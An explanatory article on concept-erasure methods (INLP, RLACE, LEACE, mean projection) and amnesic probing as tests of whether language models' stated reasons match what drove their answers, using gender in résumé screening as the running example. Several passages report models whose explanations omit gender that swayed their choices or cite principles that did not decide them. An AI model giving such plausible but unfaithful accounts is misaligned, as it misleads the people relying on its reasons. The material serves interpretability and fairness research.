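# Concept erasure as a test of whether a language model's stated reasons match what it relied on

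## What does it mean for a stated reason to reflect what a model relied on?

If someone asks a large language model why it gave an answer, it will write reasons that may or may not name what drove the answer. Researchers call those reasons faithful to the extent that they do. Concept erasure is one way to test faithfulness. Researchers edit the numbers that the model computes internally so that a simple classifier can no longer recover some concept from them, such as a person's gender or the sentiment of a review. Then they check whether the answer changes, whether the explanation changes, and whether the two agree.

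Suppose a model screening résumés answers "no" to one and gives "limited experience" as the reason. Did the candidate's gender play a part?

Nobody can assume so, or assume not. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave thirteen models matched candidate profiles, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced the men more often, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the other twelve favoured the women, by anything from 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no measurable gap. Even a known gap leaves the single refusal open. GPT-3.5-turbo decided differently within the pair in 2,577 of 48,048 cases, and in 827 of those the woman was the one who got through. So about one pair in nineteen turned on the name, some in each direction, and the rest did not. (Some of those may have turned on the particular name rather than on the gender it signals.)

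### Present, readable, relied on, mentioned

Four claims about gender are easy to confuse: that it is present in the résumé, that it can be read from the model's internal state, that the model relied on it to answer, and that the stated rationale mentions it.

Whether information about gender is present is a fact about the input, and a résumé can contain it even without a name or pronoun. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote résumés with no names and varied only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. When they asked models to guess the candidate's gender, the models scored between 0.911 and 0.980 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. Hobbies and activities gave the most information about gender. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped markers, such as baking pastries and building custom PCs, so an ordinary résumé may reveal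 less.

Readability is a property of the model's internals. The model turns each token of the résumé into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, a component called attention brings in information from other token positions, or places in the text, and a second component, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, and activations is the general word for all such vectors. A model with 40 layers that reads a 600-token résumé computes about 24,000 hidden states, so asking whether gender is readable always requires asking at which layer and position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the main line of this computation as a running sum, in which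 the hidden state at a given layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Information that an early layer adds can therefore persist through many later layers, whether or not any of them use it.

Hidden states are points in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. If résumés from women tend to land on one side of that space and résumés from men on the other, the line from one group's average to the other's is a direction for gender. To see how far a given hidden state h lies along a direction w, one multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as w·h. A linear probe works the same way. It is a classifier that computes a score

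w·h + b

and guesses "woman" if the score is above zero and "man" if it is below. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. If it guesses well, gender is readable, in the linear sense, at that layer and position.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak one, in which only some are. The success of linear probes supports the weak version, while the strong one has documented counterexamples. Barez and colleagues also define a concept broadly, as any reusable unit of information in a network, including units that people have no word for. Concept erasure can only work with concepts that people can name, because somebody has to label the examples.

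A model's answer relied on gender if removing that information, with everything else unchanged, would have changed the answer or its probability. This reliance is causal and comes in degrees. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.80 and would give it 0.74 without gender, then gender had some effect, though the candidate would probably have been told "no" either way.

Mention is the only one of the four that a reader can check just by reading the rationale. A rationale mentions a concept when it cites that concept as a factor in the decision. "She has limited experience" therefore doesn't mention gender, even though it contains a gendered word. Since a model can word its reasons differently each time, researchers usually report a mention rate, the share of rationales that cite the concept.

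### Faithful and plausible

"Limited experience" is a convincing reason to turn down an applicant, and a hiring manager who saw it would probably not ask further. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on how to evaluate explanations of language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing explanation for an account of how the model reached it.

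Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Raters who don't know how the model decided can only judge whether an explanation sounds right, and if they did know, they wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked.

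They also argue that a strict yes-or-no standard would fail every explanation. An explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it always loses something, and anyone who looks long enough will find a case where it is wrong. They call for a graded standard instead, which could show that explanations are faithful enough for one task, or for one region of inputs, but not for another.

The distinction still matters for recent models. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, applied it to models' reports about their own state. Four frontier models rated their own strain on a seven-point scale while working on a task that was impossible by design. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used a tool that was described as bringing relief but didn't change the task. The models may have written what the description made it natural to write, but Szeider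 leaves open the possibility that the description shifted some internal state and the ratings tracked it correctly. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that reading a model's explanation of its own answer helps observers predict its answers to similar questions. Across 18 models, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between the observers' accuracy and perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Depending on the model, however, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For the résumé, it is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that "limited experience" carries some information about the decision, though nobody knows yet whether this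 is one of the misleading cases.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A model can state its reasons before it answers, in a chain of thought, or after it answers, in a post hoc explanation written when someone asks why.

When a model writes a chain of thought, it computes its answer from text that includes that reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) found evidence of this in hiring. It compared reasoning about Black women and White men with otherwise equal résumés, and estimated that on average 77.5 percent of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision passed through the sentences the model had written, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Some of the sentences that pushed towards a "no" called the candidate overqualified. A sentence like that can carry the effect of gender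 into the answer without mentioning gender, so reasoning may help produce a decision and still leave out what triggered it.

A post hoc explanation has no such influence, because the model has already answered. The model produces the "no" in an answer pass over the résumé and the instructions. It then explains the "no" in an explanation pass over a longer text that also contains its answer and the question why. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees that the explanation pass uses the representation that drove the decision. It could put together a likely story from just the résumé and the "no", as an outsider would. But it could also use that representation, because it runs on the same network and has access through attention to the hidden states at earlier positions, including the one from which the model produced its answer. Which of the two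 happens in a given case is an empirical question.

### Omission and false citation

Reliance and mention are separate facts, so a given concept and a given rationale can combine in four ways. For gender and the résumé they are these:

| | The rationale cites gender | The rationale does not cite gender |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer relied on gender** | Accurate citation | Omission |
| **The answer did not rely on gender** | False citation | Accurate silence |

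A model's stated reasons can leave out something that influenced its output (an omission) or cite something that did not (a false citation). The screening model's reply does not mention gender, which is an omission if gender influenced its output and accurate if it did not.

The same reply also belongs in a second table, for experience. The model cited experience, and that citation may be accurate or false regardless of whether the rationale is accurate about gender. If the candidate's short work history and her gender both counted against her, the stated reason is true, but the rationale still omits something that mattered. If only her gender counted against her, the rationale omits the concept that mattered and cites one that made no difference.

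In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) found that a model's explanations can omit what influenced its answer or mislead readers about it. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and left the rest of the descriptions alone, it chose the new woman 70 percent of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender. On medical questions, some explanations made misleading claims about which pieces of evidence had influenced the answer.

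In an example from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Its explanation therefore seems both to cite a principle that did not decide the choice and to omit gender, which did. This case may not be typical. In the same work, on a task of predicting people's income, changing a person's sex did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changing their education level did, by a factor of about 1.4.

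The table's categories are more clear-cut than the facts they sort. Every answer depends on many things that no sensible explanation would list, such as the instruction to reply in English, so leaving something out counts as an omission only when its influence is large enough and of a kind that the reader would want to know about. Matton and colleagues avoid having to decide which influences count by defining faithfulness as the correlation between each concept's estimated effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it.

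### Why transcripts do not settle it

A transcript contains the résumé, the answer and the rationale. Anyone can read whether the rationale cites gender, which determines the column of the table. The row depends on what the model would have answered without that information, which isn't written down anywhere. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes this difficulty with a causal diagram. Hidden factors, including the model's general tendencies, influence the decision and can also shape the explanation directly, so the model may rely on a bias and produce a justification that ignores it but reads exactly like an honest one.

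Comparing transcripts gives better evidence of what a model relied on than reading a single one, if somebody controls what differs between them. The nursing example makes such a comparison and shows that gender changed the answers. But this method requires changing gender in the text while leaving everything else the same. That is easy with "a 54-year-old man" and much harder when the text indicates gender through a robotics club or a volunteering record, which may also be relevant to the job.

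Comparisons of this kind also don't show how the model computed its explanation. Suppose gender is known to have changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh notes that two accounts fit this case equally well. In one, the computation behind the explanation never used the information about gender. In the other, it used that information to arrive at a more acceptable reason, but left no trace of it in the text. More transcripts of the same kind will not distinguish between the two.

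### Why a linear probe does not settle it either

Suppose we look inside the model and a probe recovers the candidate's gender almost perfectly from the hidden state at which the model produces its "no". The model may still not have used gender in the decision. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) write in *Amnesic Probing* that a successful probe provides no evidence "for or against the actual use of this information by the model".

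Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode information that doesn't help with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with around 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. This was about as good as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that training started with. The networks were small and of an older type, and the probe was not linear, but the lesson also applies to today's models, because they learn from vast amounts of text and so encode a great deal that any particular task doesn't require. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists some of what probes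 have found in the hidden states of language models, from the grammatical structure of sentences to facts about the world, and calls these states rich and redundant compared with the model's output.

Barez and colleagues give further reasons for caution about probe results. Gender information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may have detected something correlated with gender, such as the candidate's field of study. A powerful enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. Conversely, a linear probe that finds nothing may have missed information that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

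Neither transcripts nor probes involve an intervention on the information itself. Elazar and colleagues proposed removing the concept from the hidden states and seeing what the model does without it. They used an algorithm called INLP, and later algorithms such as LEACE serve the same purpose. For the résumé, this means removing gender from the activations, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the model's answer is still "no".

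## How do INLP, LEACE and similar methods remove a concept from activations?

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) as a way to keep attributes such as gender and race out of automated decisions. The method starts with a linear probe. If the probe can predict gender from a set of hidden states, its weights show which direction it uses, and a researcher can remove that direction from the hidden states.

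### INLP

Suppose we have a few thousand hidden states from résumés, all from the same layer and token position, with the label "woman" or "man" for each. INLP then goes like this:

1. Train a linear probe on the hidden states. This gives a weight vector w.
2. Replace every hidden state h with h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on the edited hidden states, and delete its direction in the same way.
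4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label. With equal numbers of women and men, that means 50 percent.

Step 2 removes the part of h that lies along w. Afterwards w·h is zero for every résumé, so the old probe gives them all the same score. The vectors for which w·h is zero make up the nullspace of w, and step 2 moves each hidden state to the nearest point in it, an operation called orthogonal projection. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so all the rounds combine into one projection matrix. The researcher can apply that matrix to new résumés without needing their labels.

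Each round of INLP removes one more dimension if the concept has two values. In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used GloVe, a set of word vectors, and labelled words by whether they leaned towards "he" or "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. For the vectors that BERT, a language model from 2018, computes from short biographies, they used 300 classifiers. Each round removes more dimensions when the concept has more values, because the probe then has a weight vector for each value. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, ran INLP on part of speech, with 18 tags such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and a new probe was still more accurate than always guessing the most common tag.

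INLP takes many rounds because, as Ravfogel and colleagues concluded in 2020, gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions, many too subtle for people to think of. They compared ten directions that INLP had learned with ten that people had picked, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Deleting the learned directions lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4 percent, while deleting the hand-picked ones lowered it only to 80.7 percent.

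Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that removing a single direction could be enough, if it was the right one. A probe's weights point in the direction that best separates two groups, which is generally different from the direction in which the groups' averages differ. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, INLP can therefore remove more directions than necessary.

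A small example makes the difference visible. Imagine hidden states with only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Half of the résumés come from women, whose hidden states average (1, 0), and half from men, whose hidden states average (−1, 0). Across everyone, x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, which gives the covariance matrix

[[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Gender affects only the average of x₁, but a probe fit by least squares has weights proportional to (2, −1). It uses x₂ because x₁ and x₂ tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to gender, so subtracting some of x₂ cancels part of that noise and improves the prediction. After we project out (2, −1), the women average (0.2, 0.4) and the men (−0.2, −0.4), so a new probe can still detect gender. INLP's second round then deletes the one remaining dimension, which turns every hidden state into (0, 0) and removes all other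 information along with gender.

### RLACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proposed RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) to find better directions to remove than INLP does. The researcher first chooses how many dimensions to remove, often just one. Training then alternates between a probe and an eraser. The probe learns to predict gender from the edited hidden states, and the eraser adjusts its projection to make those predictions as bad as possible. INLP trains only the probe and removes the direction it learns.

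Projections of a given rank are hard to search over because a weighted average of two projections usually isn't a projection. RLACE allows these averages during the search, which is why its name includes "relaxed".

A probe predicted gender with 99.32 percent accuracy from BERT's vectors for biographies, which the researchers had first compressed to 300 dimensions. After RLACE removed one dimension, accuracy was 52.48 percent, slightly below the 53.52 percent achieved by always guessing the more common gender. Removing one dimension with INLP left accuracy at 98.98 percent, and INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to reach a level similar to RLACE's. Removing those 100 dimensions also lowered the accuracy of a classifier that predicted profession from the same vectors from 79.14 to 71.94 percent, while removing one dimension with RLACE lowered it only to 78.86 percent.

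### Linear guardedness

INLP and RLACE both look for a good edit by trial and improvement. Belrose and colleagues instead worked out exactly when an edit succeeds. They count an edit as successful if it leaves the concept linearly guarded, which means that no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties, which is true of the losses normally used to train probes. A constant guess ignores the hidden state, for example by giving every résumé a 50 percent chance of coming from a woman.

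They prove that the following three conditions are equivalent:

- The hidden states are linearly guarded against the concept.
- Every class has the same mean hidden state.
- Every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with the concept label. (The table of all these covariances is the cross-covariance matrix, Σ_XZ.)

Equal means are enough because a linear predictor's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's mean hidden state. Since the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on the group is at least its loss on that mean. So it can't do better on the real data than it would if every woman had the women's mean hidden state and every man had the men's. If the two means are equal, everyone would then have the same hidden state, and the predictor could only make the same guess for everyone.

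Conversely, if the means differ, we can take the best constant guess and lower its loss by putting a little weight on the difference.

The third condition follows from the definition of covariance. The covariance between a coordinate and the label "woman" equals the share of women multiplied by the difference between the women's mean on that coordinate and the overall mean, so it is zero when the two means are equal.

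*Null It Out* defined guardedness by accuracy, which isn't a convex loss, so the two definitions can give different results. Suppose most women are slightly to the left of the shared mean and a few are far to the right, while the men are the mirror image. The two groups have equal means, but a cut-off at the mean still classifies most people correctly.

An affine edit multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix P and adds a fixed vector c, giving Ph + c. Belrose and colleagues use the equivalence to prove that this edit produces linear guardedness exactly when P Σ_XZ = 0, whatever the value of c. For a concept with two values, this means that P must turn the difference between the class means into the zero vector.

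The most direct way to meet this condition is to project out the difference between the means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already tried this on word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, calling it mean projection. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP still scored better on a test of stereotyped associations between words. For linear guardedness, though, the theorem shows that one projection is enough when the concept has two values.

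### LEACE

Many edits meet the condition, including the useless one that sets every hidden state to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that meets it with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺ Q W (h − μ)

and it is easiest to read from the right:

- **h − μ** is how far the hidden state lies from the overall mean μ.
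- **W** is a whitening matrix, which researchers compute from the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Multiplying by it rescales the space so that the hidden states vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate.
- **Q** is the orthogonal projection onto the directions W Σ_XZ, which are the ones that covary with the concept after whitening. It keeps the part of the vector along those directions and drops the rest. For a concept with two values there is only one such direction.
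- **W⁺** undoes the whitening. (The plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse if the hidden states vary in every direction.)

The result, in the original units, is the part of h that the concept can account for linearly, and LEACE subtracts it from h. Fitting the formula requires labelled examples because Σ_XZ depends on the labels, but applying it to a new résumé requires no label.

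For a concept with two values, and a covariance matrix that has an inverse, the formula shortens to

r(h) = h − ((w·(h − μ)) / (w·d)) d

where d is the difference between the class means and w is the weight vector of the least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe's direction to decide how much to remove, and the mean difference to decide where to remove it. INLP uses w for both, and mean projection uses d for both.

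In the two-dimensional example, μ is (0, 0), d is (2, 0) and w is proportional to (2, −1). With w = (2, −1), w·h is 2x₁ − x₂ and w·d is 4, so LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂/2, 0), leaving (x₂/2, x₂). The average squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Mean projection sets x₁ to zero, so its average squared change is the average of x₁², which is 2.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Class means afterwards | Average squared change |
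|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) for both | 4 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) for both | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | (0, 0) for both | 1.5 |

The term x₂/2 is the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂ alone. Since x₂ has the same average for women and men, so does the estimate, and LEACE can add it back without making the means differ again. LEACE moves a hidden state at (3, 2) to (1, 2), while mean projection moves it to (0, 2).

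Earlier researchers preferred orthogonal projections because an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane. But guardedness only requires removing a particular direction, so the points can be projected onto different lines. Mean projection moves the example's hidden states horizontally onto the vertical axis, while LEACE uses an oblique projection, which moves them horizontally onto a slanted line closer to their original positions. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that uses the same freedom to choose the line to preserve information that a task needs.

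Oblique projections can make vectors longer, as when (0, 2) becomes (1, 2) in the example. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE throughout large models, the hidden states at some layers grew until the computation failed. They solved this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance.

LEACE reduced the accuracy of a gender probe on BERT's vectors for biographies to chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. RLACE came close to the same result on gender but took about a hundred times as long to run.

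LEACE's smaller edit mattered much more when Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of a model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit and apply LEACE at the first layer, then pass the edited hidden states on before fitting the next. Fitting each layer separately on the unedited model might not work, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Meta's LLaMA 7B normally predicted text with a loss of 0.69 bits per byte. Scrubbing with LEACE raised this to 1.73. Scrubbing with SAL, an orthogonal projection that removes the same cross-covariance, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from using token frequencies alone. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Both methods meet the condition for guardedness at the layers where they are applied, so much of the harm from SAL must have come from losing other information.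 Someone who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relied on part of speech.

Researchers still use LEACE as a component of other methods. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, erase one concept with it and measure how much harder another becomes to read. But LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. After INLP, a small nonlinear network could still recover gender from 85.0 percent of the word vectors. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that even the labels from a softmax classifier with several classes can reveal a concept that linear predictors cannot read.

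### Mean differences and midpoints

Many researchers who edit today's large models use a simpler method than LEACE. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe the difference between two groups' mean activations as the standard way to find a concept's direction. They give a practical reason for moving away from the older methods, which researchers designed mainly for a single vector that summarises a whole text. A chat model has a hidden state at every token, and labels for individual tokens are often unavailable. A tagger can label each word as a noun or a verb, but it is less clear what gender label the word "spreadsheet" should have in a woman's résumé.

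The basic edit takes the mean difference, scales it to length 1 to get a vector u, and removes the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

h − (u·h) u

This is mean projection again, though people who work on large models usually call it ablation. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that it is identical to LEACE when the hidden states are standardised, meaning they have a mean of zero and uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The two methods gave different answers in the two-dimensional example because its coordinates have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, instead of 1 and 0.

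The mean matters too. Suppose we add 10 to x₁ throughout the example, so that the women average (11, 0) and the men (9, 0). Ablation still sets x₁ to zero for everyone. The class means become equal, but the average squared change is now 102, and every hidden state ends up far from anything the model normally computes. Affine concept editing avoids this by setting the projection to a chosen value instead of zero. Karvonen and Marks choose the midpoint between the two groups:

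h − (u·h − m) u, where m = ½ (u·μ₁ + u·μ₂)

and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two class means. In the shifted example, m is 10, so the edit sets x₁ to 10 for everyone and the average squared change is back to 2. Karvonen and Marks turned to this edit after they found that ablating to zero could badly damage some models, and that Gemma-3, an open model from Google, could even stop giving valid answers.

Before scaling the mean difference to length 1, Karvonen and Marks also divide each of its coordinates by that coordinate's standard deviation, which helped preserve Gemma-3's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But this generally tilts u away from the mean difference, so the condition from Belrose and colleagues no longer holds exactly. For example, if the class means differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u points along (2, 1), and after the edit the means still differ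 by (−0.4, 0.8). This remaining difference is a little under a third of the original distance, and a new probe could detect it. Karvonen and Marks also computed their directions from a synthetic dataset and applied them to real résumés, where the mean difference may not be quite the same. Their edit is therefore better described as a close approximation to linear erasure.

### Shifting and erasing

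Researchers also often use the same mean-difference vector for additive steering, which means adding a multiple of it to every hidden state or subtracting one. Subtracting a "woman" vector shifts the hidden states but doesn't remove gender from them.

If we subtract a vector v from every hidden state, the class means become μ₁ − v and μ₂ − v. The difference between them is

(μ₁ − v) − (μ₂ − v) = μ₁ − μ₂

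which is exactly what it was before. The covariances don't change either. If a probe with weights w and constant b could read gender before the shift, then a probe with the same weights and the constant b + w·v gives every résumé the same score afterwards, so a retrained probe reads gender just as well. The theorem on affine edits gives the same result. A shift corresponds to P being the identity matrix, which leaves the difference between the means as it is.

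Shifting every activation by the same amount can look like erasure if nobody retrains the probe. In the original example, subtracting (2, 0) moves the women's mean to (−1, 0), where the men's mean used to be, and the men's mean to (−3, 0). The old probe then labels most of the women as men, so its accuracy falls towards 50 percent, even though the two groups are as far apart as before.

Like the old probe, the language model's later layers keep the same weights when steering shifts the hidden states, so steering can change the model's answers considerably. But steering shifts the hidden states for a man and a woman with matching résumés by the same amount, so the later layers can still use any difference between those states.

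A shift can erase the concept if it differs between the groups. When the label of every example is known, one can subtract (1, 0) from each woman's hidden state and add (1, 0) to each man's. Both means become (0, 0), and the average squared change is 1, compared with 1.5 for ordinary LEACE. Belrose and colleagues derive this method, Oracle LEACE, and prove that no smaller change can bring the covariance with the label to zero. Oracle LEACE requires someone to supply the label each time the edit is applied.

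Doubling the amount that ablation removes doesn't erase the concept either. Gaintseva and colleagues analyse the edit h − 2(u·h)u, which reverses the sign of each hidden state's component along u. In the example, it sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, x₂), which swaps the women's mean and the men's mean. The old probe now misclassifies most people, but a new probe trained on the edited hidden states classifies them correctly again. Testing whether an edit has erased gender therefore requires training a new probe after the edit, as INLP does after every round.

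## How does removing a concept show that an answer depends on it?

After erasing a concept at one layer, researchers can pass the edited hidden states through the rest of the model and compare the output with that of the unedited run. Elazar and colleagues named this procedure amnesic probing.

Removing a concept works as a causal test because the later layers compute the answer only from the activations they receive. If those activations no longer contain information about gender, the answer cannot depend on gender, and any change in the answer must come from losing that information. For the same reason, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that a concept must be readable from the activations for the model to rely on it, but that being readable is not sufficient to show reliance.

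The argument depends on the edit removing all of the concept and nothing else. Barez and colleagues warn that real edits can leave some of the concept in place and can also remove other information, which makes a change in the output hard to interpret.

Elazar and colleagues measured the change in two ways. Accuracy is how often the model's most probable word is the right one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities before and after the edit:

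D_KL = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability of token t before the edit, q(t) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over every token the model could produce. The result is zero if the probabilities don't change. Suppose erasing gender lowers the probability of "no" from 0.80 to 0.74, with "yes" as the only other option. The divergence is then 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.74) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.26), or about 0.01. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this change, because "no" is still the more probable answer. Accuracy also can't be measured for this candidate, because nobody knows the correct answer.

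### Two controls

Almost any edit makes a model a little worse. As a control, Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated each test after removing randomly chosen directions, as many as INLP had removed. If erasing part of speech does no more damage than removing random directions, the test gives no evidence that the model used part of speech.

The other control checks whether the edit removed the right information. A word's grammatical role correlates with its position in the sentence, for example, so erasing one may remove some information about the other. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues restored the label by attaching 32 extra numbers to each edited hidden state, with a different set for each label, and retrained only the output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the edit must have removed something that the label can't replace. If it does, the missing label is enough to explain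 the damage, although Elazar and colleagues accept that the edit may also have removed other properties and that the retrained layer may have learned to compensate.

### What BERT used to predict words

Elazar and colleagues ran these tests on BERT, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. They edited the hidden states at the last layer, just before the model turns them into word predictions. In one version, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94 percent before any edit.

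They erased six grammatical concepts, one at a time. The first two were coarse part of speech, which has 12 classes, such as noun and verb, and fine part of speech, which has 45. The third was the dependency label, which gives a word's role in the sentence, such as subject. The fourth was the named-entity label, which shows whether a word belongs to a name, and what kind of name. The last two mark whether a phrase starts or ends at the word.

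| Concept | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
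| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by between 4 and 5. Restoring the label brought accuracy to 97.3 percent, which is higher than before the erasure. Elazar and colleagues also found that adding the label and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when they had erased nothing, which helps explain the higher final accuracy.

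By contrast, erasing information about phrase starts did not harm BERT's predictions, even though a probe could detect them with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common label. The probabilities barely changed either, with a KL divergence of 0.01, the same as for random removal. BERT's last layer contained this information, but the output layer seems not to have used it.

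Across the six concepts, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (a magnitude of about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but six concepts are too few to estimate a correlation well. The phrase markers are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a probe can easily detect a concept even when erasing it makes no difference.

In another version of the experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid each word from BERT, which then had to predict it from the context, as it does in training. Accuracy was 57.0 percent before the edit, 33.3 percent after they erased coarse part of speech, and 54.6 percent after random removal. Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 percent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. BERT began to predict "rotate" where it had correctly predicted "and", and "final" in place of "a".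 It predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the edit, and for 3,982 of them afterwards. Losing part-of-speech information should cause these mistakes, whereas there is no obvious reason why general damage would.

### When INLP removes almost everything

The comparison with random directions can become uninformative when INLP removes many directions, as it did for the dependency labels. With 41 labels, INLP removes up to 41 directions in each round, and Elazar and colleagues counted 738 by the end. Erasing them cut BERT's accuracy by 87 points, to 7.1 percent, but removing random directions cut it to 12.3 percent, so only about 5 points of the loss exceeded the control. Restoring the labels didn't fully recover the lost accuracy, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

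The comparison failed when the word was hidden from BERT. INLP ran for 20 rounds, which makes 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of the space. Accuracy was 4.67 percent after both erasure and random removal, because neither edit left any information for BERT to use. The experiment therefore can't show whether BERT uses grammatical roles in this setting.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the test on three of the six concepts and compares INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which need to remove only about one direction per label. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after erasure, followed by its accuracy after removal of the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy without any edit was 94.1 percent.

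| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
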